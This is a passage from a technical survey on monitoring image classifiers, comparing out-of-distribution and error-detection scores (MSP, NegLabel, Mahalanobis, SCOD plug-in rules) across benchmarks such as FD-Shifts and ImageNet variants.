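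The result for CIFAR-10 and faces is weak, given how different the two kinds of picture look. The way images are resized can hide such a weakness. In an earlier test of a diffusion-based score on the same pair, AUROC was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller pictures, which blurs them, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Bomatter and colleagues also shrank the larger pictures.

They compared SITN only with other generative scores. SITN scored 0.946 on house numbers. In the ResNet-34 experiment described earlier, MSP scored 0.899 and ODIN scored 0.967, though the set-ups differ. They did not test closely related classes, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

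On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, SITN's AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. Its AUROC was lowest for changed contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). The flow also failed to turn large areas of plain background into proper noise, even in familiar photographs, so SITN wrongly gave some of those photographs very high scores.

### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

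A threshold of 0.95 on the larger of the two shares can flag more than 5% of familiar images. If the two statistics were independent, it would flag $1 - 0.95^2$, or almost 10%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out images in half. They use one half to compute the shares for each statistic and the other to measure how the combined score is distributed. The developer picks a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags a fraction $\alpha$ of the second half.

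They proved that with $n$ held-out images in total, the true false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. This bound is loose for ordinary amounts of data. With 5,000 images, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, it allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Getting within one percentage point of the target would take about a million images. In practice, the rate on CIFAR-10 test photographs stayed close to the target.

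A false alarm here means flagging an image from the same source as the held-out ones. The guarantee holds even for a poor flow, because the same flow processes the held-out images, but a poor flow will miss more OOD images. The number it misses depends on the images, so it cannot be bounded without assumptions about them. The guarantee also does not limit how often the monitor refuses correct predictions on blurred or brightened images, since these count as OOD. Conformal thresholds, explained in a later section, can give other scores similar guarantees.

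### Comparing images with class names

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length. Training on pairs of pictures and captions from the web brings the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The model can then classify pictures into any list of classes from their names alone:

1. Insert each class name into phrases such as "a photo of a cat", encode them and average the vectors. Call the result, scaled to unit length, $t_c$.
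2. Encode the picture and scale its vector to unit length, $h(x)$.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity $h(x)^\top t_c$ for each class, and convert it to
$$a(x, t_c) = e^{h(x)^\top t_c/\tau}$$

With the common temperature $\tau = 0.01$, raising a similarity by 0.01 multiplies $a$ by 2.7. The class with the largest value is the prediction.

*MCM* (maximum concept matching), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the equivalent of MSP:

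$$s_{\text{MCM}} = 1 - \max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_j a(x,t_j)}$$

It also has the same weakness: a picture that fits every known name badly can still get a low rejection score.

### Negative names

A model that accepts any text can also compare the picture with names outside the list. *NegLabel* (2024) adds thousands of these negative names and measures how much of the total similarity falls on the known ones:

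$$s_{\text{NegLabel}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{negative}} a(x,t)}$$

Suppose the known names are "cat" and "dog" and the negative names are "frog" and "bicycle". The table gives invented similarities for three photographs, with $\tau = 0.01$.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Frog | Bicycle | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
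| Frog | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.018 | 0.993 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |

MCM gives all three pictures the same score because the gap between cat and dog is always 0.04. For the frog, the known names contribute $e^{23} + e^{19}$ and the negative names $e^{28} + e^{17}$, so the known names make up less than 1% of the total and NegLabel rejects the picture. But it accepts the fox as readily as the cat, because no negative name fits a fox better than "dog" does. Adding "fox" to the negative names, with a similarity of 0.29, raises the fox's score to 0.95.

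The score therefore depends heavily on which negative names are used and how many there are. NegLabel takes them from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keeps those least similar to the known names. This avoids negative names that would also match images of a known class, but it tends to leave out close relatives such as "fox". If 5,000 negative names each had a similarity 0.05 below that of the right class, their combined weight would be 34 times that of the right class, so a developer has to set the threshold again whenever the list changes.

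*EOE* (envisioning outlier exposure), also from 2024, gives a language model the known class names and uses the categories it suggests as negative names. These are categories that someone might confuse with the known classes. EOE then uses a score like NegLabel's with an added penalty term. It relies on a guess about what OOD images might show, so it doesn't need the images themselves. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried a variant that requests 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, about 19,600 names in total, and it beat both WordNet and EOE on their Fi-ImageNet-1k benchmark.

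### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes pictures as well as text and answers in words. A monitor could give it the picture and the list of known classes, then prompt it to choose a name from the list or supply a better one. No one would have to prepare negative names, since the model can generate names that aren't on the list.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in this way while building their benchmark, though as an aid to human annotators. The annotators reviewed 2,597 ImageNet pictures that an earlier project had been unable to assign to any ImageNet class. For each picture, GPT-5.4 wrote a description and could name an ImageNet class or something else. The annotators also had reverse image searches, the original label and pictures of similar classes. They judged 655 pictures to be new-class inputs, found a known class in 962, and left the other 980 as undecided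 or unusable. Because the model's answer was one of five kinds of evidence, these numbers don't measure how well it would do as a monitor by itself. For many difficult pictures, even people with a great deal of help cannot settle whether the class is on the list.

A developer also has to convert a verbal answer into a score before adjusting the threshold. The score could be the probability that the model assigns to "none of these", or the share of repeated runs that end in that answer. Both require running a large model for every picture, which may take far more computation than running the classifier.

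### What "unseen" means after pretraining

A frog is a new-class input for a cat-or-dog classifier, but CLIP's training data almost certainly contained many images of frogs with captions that named them. This is an advantage for the monitor, because a second model that recognizes frogs can help it refuse the prediction.

The second model's training data changes what a benchmark measures. A high AUROC for a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 is evidence that it can detect images unlike any it was trained on, while the same AUROC for CLIP may only show that it recognizes common objects missing from a list. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that performance also depends heavily on which names are used as negatives. When they used the true names of the OOD objects, average FPR@95 fell to 13.8%, from 58.6% with the best list they could generate without knowing those names. The models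 could already tell most of these objects apart but had not been given the right names to compare them with.

Nobody can supply the right words for a fault that no one has described, such as a new kind of damage to a camera sensor. Pretraining on the web may still help if the picture resembles something with a caption, but tests on familiar animals and household objects show little about how often that will happen. The same caution applies to classifiers that start from large pretrained networks, such as the transformer that separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 so well. A more informative test would use pictures missing from both the pretraining data and the classifier's own training data, but developers who use someone else's pretrained model often can't check what it was trained on.

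## Detecting errors compared with detecting new data

Most of the results so far come from OOD tests, which measure how well a score separates images from two sources. People who rely on a classifier usually care instead about whether the label is right. Several groups have found that different scores often look best on the two tasks, so researchers can't simply use whichever test is more convenient.

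### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues first tested a perfect OOD detector, which they simulated by looking up where each image came from, rejecting all the OOD images and accepting all the others. They then counted how many wrong predictions this caught. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the known data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three came from adversarial attacks. They ran the 27 pairings on both a DenseNet and a ResNet, which gave 54 test cases.

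Even when the OOD images came from new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases the detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. The errors it accepted were on ordinary test images. Precision was perfect because every prediction on a new-class image is wrong. Recall was lower on shifted and adversarial images, and precision also fell because the detector rejected many correct predictions.

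The brightness example from the first section shows both kinds of loss. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a test mixes 10,000 original photographs with 10,000 brightened ones, and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Errors refused | Recall | Correct predictions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 of 2,590 | 76% | 8,040 |
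| 3 | 4,480 of 5,110 | 88% | 5,520 |
| 4 | 6,210 of 6,840 | 91% | 3,790 |

The detector misses the same 630 errors in every row, all on original photographs. At a factor of 2, four in five of its refusals are mistakes.

Recall also depends on how common OOD images are. If the 10,000 brightened photographs were new-class images instead, the detector would catch 94% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred came from a new class, it would catch about 14%, because ordinary mistakes would far outnumber the new-class images. A benchmark with as many OOD images as known ones can therefore overstate the share of errors that OOD detection would catch in use.

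These figures depend only on the classifier's accuracy, so they don't measure how useful real OOD scores are. Those scores also flag some ordinary errors, so researchers have to test them on errors directly.

### How the target changes the ranking

Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on the same 54 cases: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, MSP, energy, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. For every monitor that needed a threshold, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They then tested each pair of monitors for a consistent difference. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall when the task was to detect errors, but it did not stand out when the task was to detect OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the task was to detect errors.

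In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against four new-class datasets. When all the ImageNet validation images counted as safe, MSP's FPR@95 was 27.5 percentage points worse than GradNorm's. When they kept only the images that the network had labelled correctly, MSP's was 16.6 points better.

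The way FPR@95 sets its threshold explains much of this. A ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet images wrong, but the threshold must accept 95% of all known images, so it can refuse only 5%. Even if every refused image were an error, the monitor would still accept 79% of the errors. A score that is good at detecting errors therefore needs a very lenient threshold, which also accepts many new-class images. Scores that depend little on whether the label is right are less affected.

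Zhu and colleagues then tested how well nine scores detect errors across 45 classifiers. Their eight test sets were the ImageNet validation images, a newly collected version of them, corrupted images, artistic renditions and the four new-class sets. They measured the share of images on which the monitor refused a correct prediction or accepted a wrong one. With the threshold set to accept 99% of correctly classified training images, this share on VGG19, an older convolutional network, was 31.8% for MSP, 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM, a score that combines the logits with unusual directions in the features. On the transformer Swin-B, ViM beat MSP by 0.14 percentage points.

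Small differences like that one depend on the threshold. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the training images instead, ReAct did slightly better than MSP on VGG19 (21.2% compared with 21.8%). But no score consistently beat MSP by a large margin.

Whether a monitor is meant to detect errors or new data also affects how developers should build it. The ResNet-34 in Guérin and colleagues' study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images belong to the training distribution, so an OOD monitor should accept them, but they are bad examples of correct predictions. In a two-dimensional map of the features, many of them lay far from the rest of their class, and a box around the class had to be much larger to include them.

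Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple box monitor with and without the misclassified training images. Leaving those images out raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although the slight decline was statistically significant. The improvement is small, but it takes almost no extra work because developers already have the labels for these images.

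### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare scores from different research fields. It uses six image collections: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, tissue samples from CAMELYON-17, wildlife-camera photographs from iWildCam, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into 13 broad categories.

Jaeger and colleagues' evaluation includes ordinary test images and three kinds of shift. The first is unfamiliar varieties of a known class, which they take to include tissue from other hospitals and photographs from other camera locations. The second is image corruption, with 15 types at five strengths. The third is new classes. For SVHN and iWildCam, the researchers created some of these by leaving classes out of training.

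They tested MSP, entropy and maximum logit, with and without averaging over 50 dropout runs. They also tested ConfidNet, the reserve from Deep Gamblers and a similar learned confidence output by DeVries and Taylor. They ran these tests on fairly small convolutional networks. On a transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet, they tested the softmax and logit scores again and added Mahalanobis distance.

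Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified known images from the new-class tests. The usual OOD test counts it as correct to accept these images. If the benchmark counted them as failures instead, a score could do well on a new-class test by catching ordinary mistakes. Removing them leaves only correctly classified known images and new-class images, for which the two definitions of "unsafe" agree.

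The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better. AURC is much higher in the last three rows because every prediction on a new-class image is wrong, so the numbers are only comparable within a row. The transformer's advantage comes mostly from its higher accuracy, 91.6% against 73.3% for the convolutional network (CNN).

| Test images | CNN, MSP | CNN, maximum logit | CNN, ConfidNet | ViT, MSP | ViT, Mahalanobis |
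|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 70.2 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties | 230 | 233 | 232 | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 289 | 312 | 290 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 | 321 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 | 285 | 255 | 222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 533 | 544 | 552 | 456 | 470 |

MSP is the best of these scores in the first three rows on both networks. On new classes, maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance do clearly better than MSP on Tiny ImageNet and slightly worse on house numbers. Mahalanobis distance also did better than MSP on CIFAR-10 images, which are near-OOD for this classifier, although Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD scores are useful mainly for far-OOD images. On iWildCam, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on animals left out of training, with an AURC of 360 against 267.

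The learned scores did not generalize well. On ordinary tissue images, AURC was 4.08 for the Deep Gamblers reserve, 5.04 for ConfidNet and 10.1 for MSP. On tissue from other hospitals, the reserve's AURC rose to 218, much worse than MSP's 143, while ConfidNet still did better than MSP, at 132. On ordinary wildlife photographs, the reserve's 101 and ConfidNet's 143 were both much worse than MSP's 62.3. Averaging MSP over dropout runs lowered its AURC to 52.6.

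Across all the datasets, MSP or its dropout version was the best score or close to it on ordinary test sets and on every kind of shift except new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat this baseline across the whole range, but a developer with one narrow application, such as classifying tissue images, may still find a better score for it.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary software can make MSP look worse than it is. Software that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when the logits differ by about 17. Predictions rounded this way tie, so MSP can no longer rank them. This affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. The effect was negligible on the convolutional networks. Converting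 the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax avoids most of the problem, but comparisons that skipped this step may have underrated MSP on very confident networks.

### Tests on newer networks

The 2023 benchmark used small convolutional networks and a single transformer design. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, repeated the comparison on stronger ImageNet classifiers. They tested how well 20 scores detected errors by five networks, running each network on 77 shifted test sets. Of these, 75 were artificial corruptions. The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives average AUROC on three of the networks.

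| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| GEN | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| ASH | 0.657 | 0.759 | 0.578 |
| KNN | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| fDBD | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.811 |

MSP leads in every column. The contrast with OOD detection is sharpest for Mahalanobis++ on the ViT-B/16. In the new-class tests by Yang, Kim and Bahk described earlier, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 0.841 on a ViT-B/16, ahead of MSP's 0.799. When the task was to detect errors under covariate shift, it did worse than chance. The two groups may have used different trained weights, which can change Mahalanobis scores a great deal, but the gap is too large to ignore.

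Shin and Kim suggest that distances add so little because much of what they measure is how clearly an image belongs to one class, which MSP already reflects. In one experiment, they compared an image's features with those of either all the training images or only the ones in the predicted class. Using only the predicted class raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points once they combined the distance with MSP. Most of the scores that beat MSP on these networks were such combinations, which the next section covers.

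There are exceptions, such as corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where fDBD beat MSP with an AUROC of 0.801 against 0.792 on a ResNet-18, and 0.800 against 0.787 on a WideResNet. Shin and Kim tested no images from new classes, so their results cover only part of what FD-Shifts tested.

Gogulapati asked the narrower question of whether distance helps detect errors on ordinary images. The study measured how far each CIFAR-10 image's features were from the average for its predicted class, calculated from correctly classified images only. Wrong predictions were farther away, with a mean distance of 0.714 compared with 0.558 for correct ones. But distance had an AUROC of only 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. Adding distance to a score based on MSP and entropy made the ranking worse, as described in the discussion of calibration.

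Adding the distance did most of its harm among the most trusted predictions. When the monitor accepted 90% of the images, the difference almost disappeared, with 286 errors let through by the score with distance and 281 by entropy alone. The distance did not simply duplicate MSP, since their rank correlation was only 0.39, but Gogulapati suggests that much of what it added was noise. The study used a very simple distance and did not test shifted images.

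Another way to score a prediction is to alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation, blur or added noise. Their score combined how often the label stayed the same with how little the top probability changed. In 201 evaluations, its average AUROC for detecting errors on unaltered test data was lower than MSP's in every model family. On convolutional networks with frozen features, it was 0.057 lower, and the method needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

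They also showed why the extra runs add so little. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits, and suppose an alteration moves the logit vector by a distance $d$. The label changes only if the alteration closes the gap. It does so most efficiently by lowering the top logit and raising a rival by $d/\sqrt{2}$ each, so a change of label requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,d$$

The original output already contains the gap $\gamma$, so stability can add information about errors only if $d$ tends to be larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same gap. Among images with similar gaps, $d$ predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

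The method did help when the classifier's confidence was misleading. It beat the logit gap on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift that Kalita and Singh had not used for fitting. It also separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then far fewer attacks succeed.

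Together, these studies support the 2023 finding on current networks for errors on ordinary and shifted images. The evidence is weaker when new-class images are included. When Liang and colleagues added them in the EVA experiment, MSP failed at low coverage, but the gap between the top two logits did not. MSP is still a sound default, but a developer who expects new classes and plans to accept only the most confident predictions should test the gap as well.

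### Which target is right?

The argument for testing a monitor on error detection is that a monitor is supposed to prevent errors. Benchmarks include the true labels, so researchers can count errors directly. Liang and colleagues call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection a weak form of error detection, because even a perfect OOD detector would miss the classifier's errors on in-distribution images.

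Guérin and colleagues give another reason why it is hard to define the boundary between ID and OOD inputs. They cite work showing that new images almost never lie in the region spanned by the training images, even when they come from the same source. Strictly speaking, then, only the training images are certain to be ID. One could instead call a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is clear, but it applies to sets of images, and a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

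One objection to error-based tests is that a correct label on a strange image may be luck. If a network either recognized a photograph or guessed at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its accuracy of 37.9% at the highest brightness would mean that it recognized 31% of the photographs and that about 18% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. At a brightness factor of 2, lucky guesses would make up under 3% of correct answers. An error-based test counts refusing a lucky guess as a false alarm, although most engineers would be glad to refuse it.

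Following this reasoning, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal features lack the content that the output normally relies on, however confident the output is. Lucky guesses limit the AUROC of every score because a monitor cannot distinguish them from unlucky ones, but they have little effect on which score ranks first.

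A stronger argument for OOD detection is precautionary, since a score computed from the classifier may fail on the same inputs that make the classifier fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) makes this argument and proposes using both OOD monitors and error monitors. In its scheme, an OOD monitor may examine only the input, and any monitor that reads the network's features or outputs counts as an error monitor. Most of the scores in earlier sections that researchers call OOD scores would therefore be error monitors.

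They tested the idea on a network that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. This is object detection, so an image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or marked the wrong area. The input monitor checked four simple properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The error monitor drew boxes around the network's outputs for correct detections. All numbers in the table are shares of all images.

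| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors refused | Input monitor: correct refused | Error monitor: errors refused | Error monitor: correct refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

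Under strong noise, the error monitor missed nearly all the errors, while the input monitor caught them all by rejecting every image, which is sensible when four out of five predictions are wrong. In medium fog, the input monitor rejected 76% of the errors but also 79% of the correct predictions, so the error rate was 29% among accepted images, compared with 26% among all images. The error monitor lowered the rate to 24% while accepting 86% of the images.

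Dario and colleagues consider these refusals acceptable because such conditions are rare. Whether they are acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. A pilot can take over a landing, but a system without a good fallback gains little from refusing most of its inputs. Dario and colleagues also judged both monitors by the errors each caught, so their position is compatible with measuring success by errors caught and treating OOD detection as one way to catch them.

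Detecting new classes can also be useful in itself. A biologist with wildlife cameras may want to know that a species missing from the list has appeared, and a hospital may want to know about an unfamiliar disease. An error score groups such images with blurred photographs of common animals, so someone has to sort through them. New classes need a different response in these applications, so researchers should test for them separately. Even then, a high score on an OOD benchmark may not show that a method detects novelty, since *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the usual scores do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution.

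## Combining an error score with a novelty score

A deployed classifier receives both difficult images of known classes and images of new classes, which this section calls out-of-distribution (OOD) images. MSP is usually a good score for catching mistakes on known classes, but other scores are often better at detecting OOD images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, named the task of rejecting both *selective classification with OOD data* (SCOD) and proposed combining two scores. In this section, unsafe predictions are wrong predictions on known classes and all predictions on OOD images.

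### The best rule

Suppose the loss is 1 for accepting a wrong prediction on an ID input, $c$ for accepting an OOD input, $d$ for rejecting an ID input, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are OOD. For an image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the probability that the predicted label is wrong if the image is ID, and let $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ be the density of $x$ among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs.

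Weighting each outcome by how often images like $x$ come from each source gives the expected costs:

$$\text{accept: } (1-p)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + p\,p_O(x)\,c \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)\,p_I(x)\,d$$

The monitor should accept if the first cost is no higher than the second. Dividing both by $(1-p)\,p_I(x)$ gives the rule

$$r(x) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,c\,g(x) \le d$$

With $p = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, the weight on $g$ is 1/9.

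| Image | $r$ | $g$ | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.161 | Accept |
| B | 0.02 | 3 | 0.353 | Reject |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.311 | Reject |

Image B looks like a clear example of a known class, but images like it are three times as common among OOD inputs as among in-distribution inputs. One input in ten is OOD, so the chance that B is OOD is (3 × 0.1)/(3 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 25%.

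A monitor that used only $r$ could not make these decisions, because any threshold that accepts A also accepts B. A monitor that used only $g$ could not distinguish A from C. A fixed mixture of the two also fails when $c$ and $d$ change. With $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, B scores 0.187 and should be accepted, while C scores 0.306 and should be rejected. With $c = 1$ and $d = 0.33$, C should be accepted and B rejected. Any fixed score ranks B and C in the same order, so no threshold can produce both results.

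The decision also depends on $p$, the share of OOD inputs. If $p$ were 0.01, B would score only 0.050 and the monitor should accept it. If $p$ were zero, the rule would reduce to Chow's.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) and *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derived this rule at about the same time. Both proofs assume that $r$ and $g$ are known exactly.

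A rejection rule still needs $g$ even when the classifier's probabilities for the known classes are perfect. Suppose a photograph has a 9% chance of showing a dog, 1% of showing a cat and 90% of showing a fox. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats rescales the first two to 90% and 10%. Another photograph has a 60% chance of showing a dog and 40% of showing a cat. MSP rejects the second photograph first because its highest class probability is lower, even though the first is probably a fox. In an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved that in some cases like this, MSP disagrees with the best rule at every threshold.

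### Targets instead of costs

Developers often find it hard to choose values for $c$ and $d$. Franc and colleagues therefore also considered a developer who instead sets targets, such as accepting at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, and wants as few errors as possible among the accepted ID inputs. The best score again has the form $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$, where the targets determine the weight $\mu$. This also holds if the second target is instead a minimum share of ID inputs among all accepted inputs.

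They illustrated this with artificial data for which $r$ and $g$ can be calculated exactly. Each input is a single number. Three known classes follow bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs follow a narrow bell curve also centred on 3. The table shows results for the 70% and 20% targets.

| Score | AUROC for detecting OOD inputs | Error rate among accepted ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
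| $g$ alone | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| $r + 0.2g$ | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| $r$ alone | 0.76 | Cannot meet the targets |
| $r + \mu g$, with $\mu$ chosen for the targets | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The best OOD detector had the highest error rate of the three scores that met the targets. The error score failed because the classifier is fairly confident on the OOD inputs.

On real images, the gains were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, combining MSP with KNN gave an AUROC of 0.896, the same as KNN alone. The error rate among accepted ID images was 0.65%, compared with 0.67% for KNN and 0.68% for MSP. The developer can set $\mu$ so that one of the scores is practically ignored, and Franc and colleagues chose it using data that contained OOD images, so a combination tuned this way should rarely do worse than either score alone.

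In a second paper, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, dropped the limit on accepted OOD inputs and gave them a relative cost $\alpha$ instead. The developer minimizes $(1-\alpha)$ times the error rate among accepted ID inputs plus $\alpha$ times the share of OOD inputs accepted, while accepting at least a share $t$ of ID inputs. The best score is

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

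With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the weight on $g$ is 0.9. The formula does not require the share of OOD inputs, which developers seldom know and which may change over time.

### Estimating the density ratio

A developer can estimate $r$ from labelled ID images, usually as one minus the largest softmax probability. $g$ is harder to estimate because it depends on the OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues proved that no method trained only on ID data, however much, can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible OOD source. The same ID images are compatible with many OOD sources, and the best rule differs between them. A score computed from ID data alone therefore relies on an assumption about what OOD inputs look like.

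Their method, *POSCOD*, also uses an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, such as logged inputs to a classifier already in use.

1. Train the image classifier on labelled ID images and estimate $r$ from its softmax output.
2. Train a second, simple classifier on the same features to tell the ID training images from the images in the mixture.
3. Convert its output into an estimate of $g$, allowing for the ID images in the mixture.
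4. Add the two estimates using the weight above, and set the threshold on ID images.

The third step requires an estimate of how much of the mixture is OOD. This estimate is possible only if the OOD source contains no ordinary ID images. The method also assumes that a particular formula describes the second classifier's probabilities. The formula is exact if the ID and OOD features follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix.

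The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each number is the area, in percent, under the curve of total risk against the share of ID images accepted, and lower is better. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain near-OOD images.

| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| MSP plus ASH | 18.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
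| POSCOD's estimate of $g$ alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| POSCOD, both parts | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The estimate of $g$ did worse than MSP on three of the four datasets, but adding it to $r$ cut the risk by about half. Half of each mixture consisted of OOD images from the same source as the test images, so the large gain shows the value of knowing which OOD images to expect. A later section covers combinations trained this way.

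### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues' *plug-in estimators* replace $r$ and $g$ in the best rule with estimates. They proved that the extra loss from using estimates is bounded by the errors in those estimates. They considered developers who have only ID data and developers who also have an unlabelled mixture.

With only ID data, the developer combines MSP with an existing OOD score in place of $g$. With a mixture, the developer trains an extra output to tell ID images from the mixture and then corrects for the ID images it contains. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is ID, its density relative to the ID data is

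$$h(x) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,g(x)$$

On images that are certainly ID, $g$ is zero and $h$ equals $\pi$, so computing $h$ on a sample of such images gives an estimate of $\pi$. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 and a new image has $h = 1.2$. Then $g = (1.2 - 0.9)/0.1 = 3$. If the estimate were 0.95 instead, $g$ would be 5. When OOD inputs are rare, a small error in $\pi$ can therefore change the decision.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the ID-only version on a large residual network trained on ImageNet. They used two feature statistics from Xia and Bouganis in place of $g$. One is the total size of the features. The other, the *residual*, measures how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features. The table gives the area under a risk-coverage curve that counts an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as an accepted ID error. Half of the test images were OOD.

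| OOD images | MSP | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Scenes (Places) | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in beat MSP on five of eight OOD datasets when it used the residual, but was worse than MSP on all eight when it used feature size. The best rule requires a density ratio, and a different quantity is not guaranteed to work as well.

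Training on a mixture worked well when its OOD images came from the same source as the test images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and Places as OOD, it lowered the area from MSP's 0.338 to 0.199. It did slightly worse than MSP when the mixture contained general web photographs from Open Images and the test contained house numbers, with an area of 0.315 compared with 0.307. The ID-only plug-in with the residual reached 0.205 on the same test.

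### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis took a more cautious approach with *SIRC* (softmax information retaining combination). It keeps a softmax score as the main signal and increases that score only if a feature statistic is unusually low. Let $u(x)$ be an error score that is zero at full confidence, such as entropy or one minus MSP. Let $v(x)$ be a statistic that tends to be lower for OOD images, such as feature size or the negative of the residual.

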